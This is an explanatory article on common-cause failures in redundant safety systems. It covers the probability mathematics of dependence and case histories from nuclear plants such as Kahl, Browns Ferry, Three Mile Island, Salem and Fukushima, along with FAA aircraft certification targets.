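# Common-Cause Failures: What Reliability Engineering Learned About Neglected Dependence

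## Redundancy, independence and shared causes

A common-cause failure (CCF) is the failure of two or more components, within the period that matters, from one shared cause. Older texts often call it a common-mode failure. The term comes from reliability engineering, the discipline that estimates how often equipment fails. Such failures matter most where people rely on spare equipment for safety, as in nuclear power stations, aircraft, spacecraft and chemical plants. For example, a flood might disable two generators in the same basement, or a mistake in a maintenance manual might lead a crew to leave valves shut on two separate pipes.

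A system has redundancy when it has more units than its function needs, so that it keeps working if some of them fail. If a pump fails once in 1,000 demands, making it a thousand times more reliable may be impossible at any price. Buying a second pump is cheap and, on paper, achieves the same improvement, since both pumps would fail on only one demand in a million. This calculation holds only if the pumps fail independently of each other.

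### A fault tree for two pumps

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) models how component failures combine into accident sequences and estimates how probable those sequences are. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) recounts that an early calculation gave a probability of mission success so low that the agency gave up quantitative risk analysis until after the Challenger accident of 1986. The nuclear industry adopted PRA sooner and developed most of the methods for analyzing shared causes.

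The main tool is the fault tree, a logic diagram of how a system fails. Suppose a plant has an emergency cooling system with two electric pumps, either of which can deliver enough water alone, and one power supply for both. The analyst starts from the unwanted outcome, called the top event, which here is "no cooling water", and works down to the failures that could cause it. The analyst joins failures with an OR gate if any one of them is enough, and with an AND gate if all of them must happen. Here an OR gate joins "power supply fails" and "both pumps fail", and an AND gate below "both pumps fail" joins "pump A fails" and "pump B fails".

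A minimal cut set is a set of failures that stops the system and includes no unnecessary failures. This system has two such sets, the power supply alone and the two pumps together. Losing the power supply and pump A would also stop the water, but that set is not minimal because losing the power supply is enough.

To quantify the tree, the analyst needs each component's unavailability, the probability that it does not work when needed. In this example, each pump has an unavailability of 1 in 1,000 and the power supply has an unavailability of 1 in 100,000.

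### The product rule and the general rule

For two independent events the probability that both happen is the product of their separate probabilities:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)

For the pumps this gives 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. Including the power supply raises the probability of the top event to about 11 in a million, nearly all of it from the supply.

The rule that always holds is a different one:

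P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

P(A) and P(B) are marginal probabilities, the probability of each event on its own. P(B given A) is a conditional probability, the probability of B given that A has happened. Two events are independent if learning that one happened does not change the probability of the other. In that case P(B given A) equals P(B), and the general rule reduces to the product rule.

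Now suppose that each pump still fails once in 1,000 demands, but the second fails in 1 of every 20 cases in which the first has failed. The probability that both fail is then 0.001 × 0.05, or 5 in 100,000, which is fifty times the earlier answer. The probability of the top event rises to about 6 in 100,000, and joint pump failure replaces the power supply as its main cause. An engineer who trusted the first calculation would spend money on a better power supply, which can remove at most a sixth of the risk.

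It takes very little association to do this. Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004), in *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, a report for Sandia National Laboratories, give a formula that connects the joint probability to the ordinary correlation coefficient r, counting each event as 1 when it happens and 0 when it does not. With a and b for the two marginals:

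P(A and B) = ab + r√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))

Solving for r with the pumps' numbers gives a correlation of about 0.05. When failures are rare, the product ab is so small that the second term is much larger, even at a correlation that people in most fields would treat as zero.

### Which way the error runs

Two failures are positively dependent when each makes the other more likely, and negatively dependent when each makes the other less likely. Rausand's lectures on risk assessment, *Common Cause Failures*, give the example of two machines that heat or shake each other. While one is down for repair, the other runs in milder conditions and is less likely to fail. Rausand considers positive dependence usually more relevant in reliability work.

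Positive dependence raises the probability that all of several events happen, and it lowers the probability that at least one of them does. The second half follows from the first, because

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

and a larger overlap leaves a smaller total. Ferson and colleagues illustrate the range with two events of probability 0.29 and 0.22. The figure 0.446 below follows from their formula.

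| Relation between the events | Both happen | At least one happens |
|---|---|---|
| As little overlap as possible | 0 | 0.51 |
| Independent | 0.064 | 0.446 |
| As much overlap as possible | 0.22 | 0.29 |

Whether the product rule underestimates a system's risk depends on which combinations of failures disable the system. If one pump is enough, the plant loses cooling only when both fail, and neglecting positive dependence makes the estimate too optimistic. If the plant needs both pumps at once, it loses cooling when at least one fails, and neglecting the dependence makes the estimate slightly too pessimistic. The estimate is 2.00 failures in 1,000 demands under independence, against 1.95 with the 1-in-20 figure. Here, dependence multiplies the first system's risk by fifty but reduces the second's by about 2.5 per cent. The gap between the two effects is much smaller when events are as common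 as those in the table.

When two pumps' failures are positively dependent, their successes are too, so the chance that both work rises along with the chance that both fail. Multiplying the success probabilities of steps that must all succeed therefore underestimates the chance that they all do, if the steps tend to succeed or fail together.

### What the marginals alone can establish

Often an analyst knows how frequently each component fails and has no idea how the failures relate. The possible answers still have limits, known as the Fréchet bounds after the mathematician who proved in 1935 that no tighter ones exist without further information:

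max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(a, b)

max(a, b) ≤ P(A or B) ≤ min(1, a + b)

The first line follows from basic rules of probability. The probability of A or B is a + b minus the joint probability. Since the probability of A or B cannot exceed 1, the joint probability is at least a + b − 1. It also cannot be negative, so its lower limit is the larger of 0 and a + b − 1. For the upper limit, the joint probability equals a times the probability of B given A, and also b times the probability of A given B. Both conditional probabilities are at most 1, so the joint probability cannot exceed either a or b.

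For the two pumps, the bounds on the probability of joint failure are zero and 1 in 1,000. The upper bound is a thousand times the product rule's answer and equals the unavailability of a single pump, so in the worst case the second pump adds no protection. An analyst who is sure that any dependence is positive can raise the lower bound to one in a million, but the upper bound does not change. Adding more identical pumps does not lower it either, because the upper bound on the probability that all n fail is the smallest of their individual failure probabilities. The bounds are also wide for larger probabilities. Three events with even odds have a joint probability of 12.5 per cent if they are independent, and anything from 0 to 50 per cent if nothing is known about how they relate.

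Ferson and colleagues give a fuller example, adapted from a 1981 fault tree handbook, in which a pump fills a tank with compressed air. The tank bursts if it is defective, if a certain relay sticks, or if the pressure switch fails together with any of three components on the back-up shutdown path. If all these events are independent, the probability of a burst is about 3.5 in 100,000 per demand. With no assumptions about dependence, it could be anywhere from 3 to 14 in 100,000.

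Nearly all of that extra width comes from the one AND gate. If the gate's inputs are independent, it contributes almost nothing, because it multiplies two small probabilities. The total is then roughly the tank's failure probability plus the relay's, since either failure can cause the rupture by itself. If the inputs may be dependent, the gate alone could contribute up to 10 in 100,000.

Ferson and colleagues also tried a mild correlation of 0.15 at that gate, using a different formula from the one above, and the result barely changed. With the earlier formula, the same correlation allows a total of up to roughly 5.2 in 100,000. A correlation figure for rare events therefore means little unless the reader knows which formula it was used with.

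They conclude that analysts should assume nothing about dependence by default, and must justify any narrower answer with evidence. This is a sound guard against false precision, but it is less useful to a designer deciding whether to buy a second pump, because a range from no risk to the risk of one pump does not settle the question. The designer needs an estimate of the conditional probability, and knowing where the dependence comes from helps produce one.

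### Dependence the tree shows, and the remainder

Some dependence is visible in the design. If the two pumps share a power supply, the analyst can model the dependence correctly by drawing the supply as its own event in the fault tree. Another visible kind is the cascade, in which one failure causes the next, as when one pump stops and the other fails under the extra load. An analyst who knows the mechanism can include it in the model too.

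Rausand calls this explicit modelling, and he lists shared equipment, lost utilities, human errors, and events such as lightning or floods among the causes that analysts treat this way. In his example, two sensors should detect high pressure. They can fail separately, but solids can also plug the pipe connection they share, or someone can miscalibrate both. The analyst gives each shared cause its own place in the tree.

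No analyst can list every such cause. Analysts represent the rest with a single event, "these components fail together from some shared cause", and estimate one probability for it. In the pumps' tree, this event would form a third minimal cut set, alongside the power supply and the pair of separate pump failures. PRA usually reserves the name common-cause failure for this residual class and estimates its probability with parametric models such as the beta factor. Which failures belong to the class depends on what the analyst knows. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, classify the plugged connection as a common-cause failure even though their tree shows it explicitly, and they recommend explicit modelling where data support it.

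They also report that, after almost five decades of analysis, common-cause failure still has no generally accepted definition. What an investigator counts therefore depends on the definition used. A 2004 nuclear definition covers component faults that exist together or within a short interval, while NASA's 2002 definition covers failures during the same mission. The functional-safety standard IEC 61508 counts only cases in which the whole system fails, so two failed sensors out of four might not qualify. Smith and Watson's 1980 definition, which Rausand and Lundteigen think is perhaps the most comprehensive, excludes cascades.

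The harm from a shared cause also depends on how soon failures are found. Rausand gives the example of gas detectors in a room that has become humid. The damp will probably ruin several of them, though perhaps months apart. Technicians who test the detectors every week will find and replace each one as it fails, so the room stays protected, but with yearly tests several may have failed by the time gas escapes. This is why the definition at the start includes "within the period that matters".

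The analyst must also decide which components the lumped event covers. A set of similar components that analysts judge liable to fail together is usually called a common cause component group. Staff at the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, warn that uncertainties in this modelling can lead analysts to overestimate the potential for common-cause failure, and they list the treatment of these groups among the areas where guidance needs revision.

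### Root cause and coupling factor

A shared cause has two parts, a root cause and a link that exposes more than one component to it. Suppose two relief valves on one vessel should each open when the pressure reaches 10 bar, but the calibration procedure misprints the setting as 14 bar. A technician follows the procedure on both valves, and neither opens at 10 bar. The root cause is the misprint, and the link is the use of the same procedure on both valves.

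The misprint is the root cause of each valve's failure. Both valves failed because they went through the same procedure, which is the coupling factor. To find coupling factors, Rausand advises looking for similarities, such as the same design, software, maintenance staff, procedures or location. These similarities are often deliberate, because buying identical valves and training one crew to one procedure saves money and probably reduces mistakes on each valve.

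The plant can remove a root cause by proofreading the procedure. Or it can remove the coupling by having a second crew set the second valve from an independently written procedure, so that a misprint in one procedure disables only one valve and the other still protects the vessel.

Rausand and Lundteigen point out that measures against root causes reduce both dependent and independent failures, so they may not reduce the shared fraction, the proportion of failures that come from shared causes. Suppose a plant records 100 valve failures over some years, 10 of them from shared causes. If better maintenance halves every kind of failure, 50 remain, 5 of them shared, and the fraction is still a tenth. If the improvement affects only the wear of individual valves and prevents 50 independent failures, 50 remain, 10 of them shared, so the shared fraction doubles to a fifth even though the valves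 fail half as often.

If the second pump still fails in 1 of 20 cases in which the first has, halving each pump's unavailability to 1 in 2,000 only halves the chance that both fail, from 5 to 2.5 in 100,000. The product rule, which assumes independence, would give a fourfold drop. Getting more than a halving requires lowering the conditional probability by weakening the coupling between the pumps, through physical separation, different hardware or software, or different people. However, Rausand and Lundteigen note that some industries avoid diversity because mixed equipment adds complexity and gives maintenance crews more chances to make mistakes.

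## How redundant safety systems failed together in nuclear plants

Nuclear engineers first argued at length about common-cause failure in a dispute over the system that shuts a reactor down. In a rapid shutdown, called a scram, control rods move into the core within seconds and stop the chain reaction. Ordinary mishaps, such as the loss of a feedwater pump, can require a scram. The industry calls these mishaps anticipated transients because every plant expects some. In an anticipated transient without scram (ATWS), the rods stay out after such a mishap. The pressure can then rise far enough to threaten the reactor vessel, and the core may melt.

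### The dispute over the shutdown system

Until 1966, US designers counted on the containment building to hold whatever a damaged core released, according to *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021). That year, experts reviewing two large new reactors recognized that a molten core might break through both the vessel and the building. The reactor maker General Electric (GE) proposed emergency cooling so redundant that it would become the main defense, and put redundancy ahead of diversity. Clifford Beck, an adviser at the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the NRC's predecessor, replied that GE had missed the value of "independent lines of defense which differ in nature and in objective". The AEC kept its containment requirements, but its task force endorsed the idea of making cooling so reliable that a meltdown would not be credible.

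E. P. Epler, a consultant to the AEC's advisory committee on reactor safety, objected that this relied on the shutdown system alone to protect the public. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Anticipated Transient Without Scram* dates his warning to February 1969. Epler estimated that scrams failed about once in 1,000 demands, allowing for shared causes such as an electrical fire or a manufacturing defect common to all the redundant parts. Transients happened about once a year at each plant, so a country with 1,000 reactors could expect about one failed scram a year.

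GE put the odds of an ATWS below one in 400 trillion, or 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁵. Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the AEC, called the figure "nonsense" and told his superiors that GE was using "fake probabilities". Wellock reports that other experts in the United States, Canada and Britain estimated the odds at between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000.

If five parts each fail once in 1,000 demands and their failures are independent, all five would fail together once in 10¹⁵ demands. Epler doubted that calculating random failures alone was useful when common-mode failures might be far more frequent. Samanta and Mitra (1981), in *Modeling of Multiple Sequential Failures During Testing, Maintenance and Calibration*, credit him with the first article on dependent failures.

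GE's engineers knew about shared causes of failure. Jacobs (1970), in *The Common Mode Failure Study Discipline*, describes a study of common-mode failures in support of GE's shutdown system. The ground rules limited the study to functional failures, applied one at a time. Such a study can show that a design survives the shared causes its analysts considered, but not how often other shared causes occur.

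### The relays at Kahl

Epler could cite a real case, at the Kahl reactor in West Germany. The NRC staff report *Anticipated Transients Without Scram for Light Water Reactors* (1978) describes it in detail. The reactor used relays supplied by GE, with electric coils that held the contacts closed during normal operation. Cutting the power should have let the contacts open and triggered a scram. The design was meant to be fail-safe, since a loss of power would also shut the reactor down.

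The plant replaced all its scram relays, and the system passed a test before restart. But the manufacturer had not properly cured a protective coating on the new relays. Over about two weeks, heat from the coils hardened the coating and stuck the contacts shut. A routine test then showed that every scram relay had failed. The crew of the Monticello reactor in Minnesota caught a partial failure of the same kind before that plant began operating.

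In the previous section's terms, the root cause was the badly cured coating, and the coupling factor was the use of identical relays from one factory, all continuously energized. The relay type had a long, successful record, and the trouble seems to have begun when the manufacturer moved production to another factory. The test before restart could not have found the fault, because it was not designed to detect contacts that stick only after days of heating.

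The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the utilities' research body, left the Kahl failure out of its estimate of scram reliability, arguing that it should no longer count because the manufacturer had corrected the fault. NRC staff responded with the example of a system that has ten possible shared failures, each occurring once in 10,000 reactor-years. One of them will probably appear within the first 1,000 reactor-years, and correcting it removes only a tenth of the risk. The staff's argument depends on how many undiscovered causes remain, which nobody knew. EPRI would have been right if a single cause had accounted for most of the risk.

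More operating experience could not show within a reasonable time whether scrams were reliable enough. According to the NRC staff, showing that scrams fail no more than once in a million demands would take 58,000 reactor-years without a failure for 50 per cent confidence, and some 250,000 for 95 per cent. The staff had nearly 700 reactor-years of relevant experience, from which they estimated that scrams failed between 1 and 10 times in 100,000 demands. That rate implied about two dangerous events in 10,000 reactor-years, compared with their proposed objective of one in a million reactor-years.

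In 1973 the AEC's regulatory staff therefore proposed that new plants have a second shutdown system, separate from the first and of a different type. They later dropped this proposal and asked instead for equipment that would limit damage if an emergency shutdown (scram) failed. Manufacturers and utilities disputed the need and objected to the cost.

### How the Reactor Safety Study handled dependence

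While this dispute continued, the AEC commissioned the first full probabilistic risk assessment of nuclear plants. Norman Rasmussen of MIT led the work, which the NRC published in October 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*, better known as WASH-1400. His team had very little data on shared failures, so they set a lower and an upper limit on each joint probability and chose a value between them.

For two components with failure probabilities a and b, the lower limit was ab, the probability that both fail if their failures are independent. The upper limit was the smaller of a and b, which is also the upper Fréchet bound. The lower limit was higher than the lower Fréchet bound because the team ruled out negative dependence.

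They then assumed that the true value followed a lognormal distribution between these limits, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve. The median of that distribution is the geometric mean of the limits, the square root of their product. For two identical units that each fail once in 1,000 demands, the calculation is:

lower limit = 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

upper limit = 0.001

estimate = √(0.000001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.00003

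The geometric mean is about 3 in 100,000, roughly 32 times the product rule's figure and 1/32 of the upper limit. Using it amounts to assuming that when the first unit fails, the second also fails 1 time in 32. The team used the geometric mean for what they called loose coupling, and judged case by case how strongly failures were connected.

For two identical units with failure probability p, the formula always sets this conditional probability at √p, without any evidence about the components. If better manufacturing reduces p from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, the assumed chance that the second unit fails with the first drops from about 1 in 32 to 1 in 100, even though a misprinted maintenance procedure would still disable both.

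Adding units has a similar effect. For n identical units, the formula gives p raised to the power (n + 1)/2. If each unit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the estimate is one in a million for three units and one in a billion for five. Each extra unit cuts the estimate by a factor of about 32, without limit. If a single cause disabled every unit once in 100,000 demands, the true probability of losing them all could never fall below that, however many units the plant had. Samanta and Mitra note that, in general, the method underestimates dependent failure more as the independent failure probability shrinks, because a very low lower limit pulls the estimate down.

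The choice of distribution also affects the result. Samanta and Mitra tried several others between the same limits. With an ordinary bell curve, the median is halfway between the limits, which for the two units is about 5 in 10,000, or 16 times the lognormal answer. They considered the lognormal choice unjustified, but noted that the lack of data made any other choice equally hard to justify. The beta-factor model, a rival method that Fleming published in 1975, starts from recorded failures instead.

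### The Lewis review

In 1977 the NRC appointed a group of seven under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, published in September 1978, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues criticized the study for "an inadequate treatment of common cause failure". Samanta and Mitra report that they also called the use of the geometric mean arbitrary. The group could not tell whether the study's probability of a core melt was too high or too low, but they were certain that the error bands were too narrow.

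The group found mistakes in both directions. The study's handling of shared causes probably made its estimates too low, but it also often borrowed cautious assumptions from regulation and gave operators little credit for improvising during an accident, which tended to make the estimates too high. The group was also unconvinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people contributed as little to the risk as the study claimed.

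Lewis and colleagues judged fault-tree and event-tree analysis sound and recommended that the NRC use it more widely, provided that analysts had adequate data or enough expertise to make credible judgments. Where the data supported only upper and lower limits, analysts could still use the method if they stated the results properly. One member of the group, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever give high confidence that core melts were much rarer than experience had already shown.

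Samanta and Mitra quote the group as saying that most models of dependence "will not give wildly different answers". An analyst could use any of them if the estimate included the uncertainty from the choice of model. The sixteenfold gap between the lognormal and the ordinary bell curve shows how large this uncertainty can be.

In 1979 the NRC partly rejected the study, but the study's supporters still defended its numerical results. An industry reply, *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, argues that these results were at worst too optimistic by less than a factor of four, and were more likely too pessimistic.

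### Browns Ferry, 1975

Some of the group's doubts came from an earlier accident. On 22 March 1975, workers at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama were using a candle to check for air leaks where cables passed through a wall. The flame set fire to the foam that sealed the opening. The fire burned for about seven hours and damaged more than 1,600 cables.

The plant's emergency cooling systems had their own pumps and pipes, and engineers regarded them as separate lines of defense. But their cables ran close together through the same rooms, and the fire disabled all the emergency core cooling systems of the first reactor. Its operators used pumps intended for other purposes to keep the core covered with water, and it did not melt. Lewis and colleagues thought the Reactor Safety Study gave too little credit to this kind of improvisation.

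Rubel (1976), in *Tiger in the Fault Tree Jungle*, lists the fire among two dozen real or typical common-mode failures, and names poor cable separation, inadequate firefighting equipment and the flame test itself as its causes. Rubel, an engineer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, broke the probability of such a failure during an emergency into three parts:

P(joint failure in an emergency) = P(a shared flaw exists) × P(nobody removes it first, if it exists) × P(the emergency triggers it, if it remains)

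This is the general multiplication rule, so it does not assume independence. Rubel thought that tests or harmless failures would reveal most serious flaws before an emergency, as happened at Kahl. Rubel's estimates were personal judgments. For a cable fire, Rubel put the third probability anywhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 2, depending on which safety equipment the fire damaged.

Rubel also doubted that fault trees would have uncovered most of the flaws on the list. An analyst draws a tree from what the designers know about the plant. If nobody has noticed that two cables share a tray, their failures will appear in the tree as separate events. Engineers have to find the shared tray by inspecting the plant.

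In 1980 the NRC issued fire protection rules that addressed the way a single fire could disable redundant equipment, as well as the fire itself. Plants had to keep one set of shutdown equipment free of fire damage. For redundant cables and equipment outside the containment, one accepted method was to separate them with a barrier that could withstand fire for three hours. Another was to separate them by 20 feet of clear space and install fire detectors and automatic extinguishing equipment.

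### Three Mile Island, 1979

A pressurized-water reactor heats water in steam generators, which carry heat away from the core. If the main feedwater pumps stop, an auxiliary system supplies water to the steam generators. The second reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had three auxiliary pumps, two electric and one driven by steam. On 28 March 1979 the main pumps stopped and all three auxiliary pumps started, but no water reached the steam generators because a valve was closed on each of the two lines downstream of the pumps.

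The crew had closed both valves during a test two days earlier and had probably never reopened them. The three pumps had different power sources, but this gave no protection because all their water flowed through those valves. An operator found the valves closed after about eight minutes and opened them. Investigators judged that the delay had made little difference to the outcome. The core melted mainly because a relief valve had stuck open and let cooling water escape, while the operators, misled by their instruments, reduced the emergency water supply.

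The Reactor Safety Study had already included a very similar error. Samanta and Mitra describe how the study considered an operator who leaves each of three pairs of auxiliary feedwater valves closed after a monthly test. Rasmussen's team treated these mistakes as dependent because the same procedure covered all three pumps one after another. Earlier work by Samanta and colleagues had ranked this as the most important human error for core melt following a transient.

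Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues complained that the NRC was not acting on the study's findings. They named transients, small leaks of cooling water and human error as contributors to risk that its research and regulation neglected. All three occurred at Three Mile Island. Afterwards, the NRC made plants analyze the reliability of their auxiliary feedwater systems, display the systems' flow in the control room, and have someone independently check that crews had returned equipment to service correctly.

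Samanta and Mitra argued that common-cause models often ignore the order in which human errors spread. A technician works through identical components one after another, so a mistake on the first of three valves can carry over to the other two, but a mistake that begins at the third affects only that valve. Hardware failures have no such order, since the breakdown of any one part may damage the others. Samanta and Mitra therefore concluded that test and maintenance errors need their own model.

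### Salem, 1983, and the shutdown rule

The dispute over scrams was still unresolved when partial failures began in US plants. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *When Never Isn't Quite Long Enough* recounts one from June 1980, when workers were shutting down the third Browns Ferry reactor for planned maintenance. When they ordered a scram, 76 of the 185 control rods failed to go in fully. The rod drives on one side of the core push water into a shared volume as they operate, and that volume was already full.

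Manufacturers had argued that rods and their drives were extremely unlikely to fail together at short notice. The rods had not broken, but their drives depended on a shared drain. NRC staff had estimated in 1978 that inserting half the rods would almost certainly keep pressures acceptable, but they noted that the distribution of the rods also mattered. In this case, the failures were concentrated on one side.

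A failure at Salem, in New Jersey, finally ended the delay. Electric current holds up the control rods in this type of reactor, so interrupting the current makes them fall. The current passed through two circuit breakers, and opening either one was enough to interrupt it. At 12:21 a.m. on 25 February 1983, low water in a steam generator triggered the automatic shutdown signal, but neither breaker opened. The operators shut the reactor down by hand 25 seconds later, according to What is Nuclear's *The 1983 Salem ATWS Event*. The reactor was at only 12 per cent of full power, which gave them more time than they might have had at higher power.

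Each breaker should have opened when a small device inside it lost voltage, but wear and poor lubrication had made both devices stick. The manual switch worked because it also powered a second coil in each breaker that could open it. The automatic system was not connected to that coil.

Investigators then discovered that the same failure had occurred three days earlier. The operators had shut the reactor down by hand that time too, and had not noticed that the breakers had failed to respond to the automatic signal. The successful manual backup had hidden the shared fault, so nobody repaired it before the breakers were needed again.

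The NRC required plants with this design to connect the automatic signal to the second coil, and to review every unplanned shutdown properly before restarting. In 1984, fifteen years after Epler's warning, it issued the ATWS rule. Pressurized-water plants had to install equipment, independent of the normal shutdown system, to stop the turbine and start auxiliary feedwater. Plants from two manufacturers, Combustion Engineering and Babcock & Wilcox, also had to install a second scram system that was different from the first. Boiling-water plants needed another way to insert the rods, an automatic shutoff for the recirculation pumps to reduce power, and a strong enough system for injecting a neutron-absorbing liquid.

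The NRC's *Regulatory Effectiveness of the Anticipated Transient Without Scram Rule*, published in 2003, reports no total failure of a US shutdown system since 1984. Automatic scrams had fallen from about four per reactor-year in 1983 to one every two years. This alone reduced the frequency of ATWS nearly tenfold, because a shared fault in the shutdown system leads to an ATWS only when a scram is needed. However, circuit breaker problems continued, and reliability estimates still had wide uncertainty.

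### Fukushima Daiichi, 2011

Fukushima Daiichi, on Japan's Pacific coast, had six reactors and 13 emergency diesel generators. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut every outside power line, and the available generators started. About 50 minutes later a tsunami flooded the site, and only one generator, at the sixth reactor, kept supplying power. It served the fifth and sixth reactors, whose cores survived. The cores of the first three reactors, which had been running when the earthquake struck, melted.

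Most of the generators used seawater for cooling, but three were air-cooled, which removed their dependence on the pumps on the shore. Two of those three stood above the flood and remained undamaged. However, they still depended on switchgear in a basement that flooded, so their power could not be distributed.

The plant's operator had estimated a maximum tsunami of about 6 meters. The ground around the first four reactors was 10 meters above sea level, but the wave reached roughly 14 to 15 meters. Everything placed low on the site therefore depended on the same estimate. Another generator in the same basement would have added almost no protection, while one on higher ground with its own switchgear might have kept working.

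Rubel's list includes an earlier case in which three emergency generators failed to take up their load because their engine room was too cold and their speed governors responded slowly. Rubel considered the risk appreciable because a plant is also more likely to lose outside power in extreme cold. This makes Rubel's third factor, the chance that the emergency triggers the flaw, high. Similarly, the natural disaster at Fukushima both created the need for the generators and disabled them.

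Japan set up a new nuclear regulator in 2012, and its 2013 standards required stronger tsunami protection and additional power supplies. In March 2012 the NRC ordered US plants to prepare for the loss of all alternating-current power, with portable pumps and generators protected from natural disasters. The order required plants to plan for all their installed AC supplies failing together, without first identifying a cause.

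### How far independence understated the risk

There is good evidence that reactor manufacturers' early estimates badly understated the risk of scram failure by assuming independence. The NRC staff reported that the manufacturers' calculations from component data either omitted common-mode failures or added them by arbitrary methods. Several groups also estimated scram reliability from operating records, which allows the manufacturers' estimates to be compared with measured data.

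| Estimate | Basis | Chance of failure per demand |
|---|---|---|
| General Electric, in the dispute with Epler | Manufacturer's calculation | 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| EPRI, before 1978 | Operating record, with Kahl excluded | 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| AEC staff, 1973 | Operating record, with two failures | 6.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| NRC staff, 1978 | Operating record, with Kahl as the only failure | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| NRC, 2003 | Component models, including shared causes | 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ to 5.7 × 10⁻⁵ |

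The three estimates from operating records are values at 50 per cent confidence. Estimates from whole-system records include shared causes because they count every system failure, whatever its cause. The 1978 figure rests on a single event at Kahl, which is weak evidence, and EPRI's figure is much lower because it does not count that event. Yet even EPRI's figure, based on no failures, is about a billion times higher than GE's.

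The one failure is also strong evidence by itself against GE's probability. Monthly tests over 700 reactor-years come to about 8,400 tests. If GE's probability had been correct, the chance of finding even one failed shutdown system among them would have been about 2 in 100 billion. Some plants may well have had better systems than Kahl, but no plausible difference between designs explains a gap that large.

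EPRI's researchers thought the later models erred the other way. *Anticipated transients without scram*, an article on EPRI's work, argues that they predict significantly more events than had occurred. This is a fair objection to the higher estimates, and the 2003 range is below the 1978 figure. But plants changed their equipment and maintenance between those years, so the lower range does not prove that the 1978 figure was wrong.

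The Reactor Safety Study did allow for dependence, though crudely. Before the study, AEC officials generally thought of a major accident as a one-in-a-million event. The study's draft put the figure at about 1 in 17,000, nearly sixty times higher. Wellock lists common-cause events, human error and small leaks among the main contributors, so shared causes explain only part of the increase.

Operating experience offers only a weak check on that number. If the chance of a core melt is 1 in 17,000 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one in the nearly 700 reactor-years counted by 1978 is about 4 per cent. The core at Three Mile Island melted in 1979. If the study underestimated the risk by a factor of four, the most its industry defenders allowed, the chance rises to about 15 per cent. One accident is not enough to show which figure is right. Even if the study's estimate was too low, that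 would not prove it had mishandled dependence, because the main causes of the accident were a stuck relief valve and the operators' misreading of their instruments.

Later assessments usually included shared causes in their models. The IAEA's *Procedures for conducting common cause failure analysis in probabilistic safety assessment* (1992) reports that most recent assessments had found them to be significant contributors to core damage. It lists diesel generators, pumps and motor-operated valves among the important components, along with scram breakers for US plants. These model results, however, show how much of the calculated risk came from shared causes. Testing them against experience requires counts of both failures and demands, which analysts later collected for US equipment.

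Browns Ferry and Fukushima cannot test ordinary common-cause estimates, because those estimates usually exclude fires and floods, which analysts are supposed to model separately. An analyst could have accurately estimated the chance that a shared maintenance fault would disable two diesel generators and still have missed the tsunami. At Fukushima, the error was in the estimate of the wave's height, and the safety of all the low-lying equipment depended on that estimate.

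Three cores melted at Fukushima, but one tsunami set off all three accidents. Counting them as three independent accidents overstates the evidence they provide, for the same reason that multiplying the generators' failure probabilities would have overstated the protection the generators gave.

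## How redundant systems failed together in aircraft and spacecraft

To get a new airliner approved in the United States, designers have to show the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that a disaster is much rarer than any test could measure. The FAA calls a failure condition catastrophic if it would kill several people, usually with the loss of the airplane. Under the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the guidance for a rule revised that year, no single failure may lead to a catastrophic condition, and the average probability of such a condition should be on the order of one in a billion or less per flight hour.

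### Where one in a billion comes from

British authorities derived the figure from their work on Concorde in the 1960s. They estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours, and that roughly a tenth of them came from faults in aircraft systems. They therefore allowed one such accident in ten million hours for all the systems together. Checking every hazard against a joint total proved impractical, so they assumed that an airplane has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

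10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹

The FAA adopted the approach in 1982. The International Federation of Airworthiness reports that the European regulator plans to apply the same limit to electric aircraft that carry passengers over congested areas.

This budget holds even if the 100 conditions are dependent, because the probability that at least one of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their probabilities. Dependence matters within each condition, where the analyst multiplies the probabilities of individual failures.

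Analysts have little choice but to multiply probabilities to show that a design meets the target of one failure in a billion flight hours. A fleet of 1,000 airplanes that each fly 3,000 hours a year would need 333 years to accumulate a billion hours, and demonstrating the target with 95 per cent confidence would take about three billion hours without a failure. No part has a record like that, and the FAA almost never accepts that a single failure is improbable enough. Applicants therefore rely on combinations of failures. If an airplane can fly on any one of its three hydraulic systems, and each fails once in 1,000 flight hours, all three fail in the same hour once in a billion hours, provided they fail independently.

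If one in every 1,000 failures of a hydraulic system comes from a cause that disables all three systems, the airplane loses all its hydraulics about once in a million hours, a thousand times more often than the target allows. The airplane could meet the target only if shared causes accounted for at most one in a million of each system's failures. No airline records enough hydraulic failures to check a fraction that small.

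### How the FAA guards the multiplication

The FAA's main safeguard is its definition of a single failure, which includes any set of failures that the applicant cannot show to be independent. Since the FAA does not allow a single failure to be catastrophic, a designer who cannot show that two systems are independent gets no credit for having two. Ferson and colleagues similarly advise analysts to justify independence instead of assuming it.

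The FAA describes three kinds of study for testing that independence:

- Zonal safety analysis goes through the airplane area by area and examines what sits close together. It might find that a leak from one system would drip onto the wiring of another, or that an installer could route two supposedly separate cables through the same clamp.
- Particular-risk analysis starts from an event outside the systems, such as a fire, a bird strike, a burst tire, lightning or the breakup of a fast-spinning machine. It then traces everything that the event could damage.
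- Common-mode analysis starts from the failures that the fault tree combines, and looks for errors in specification, design, manufacture, installation or maintenance that could produce all of them.

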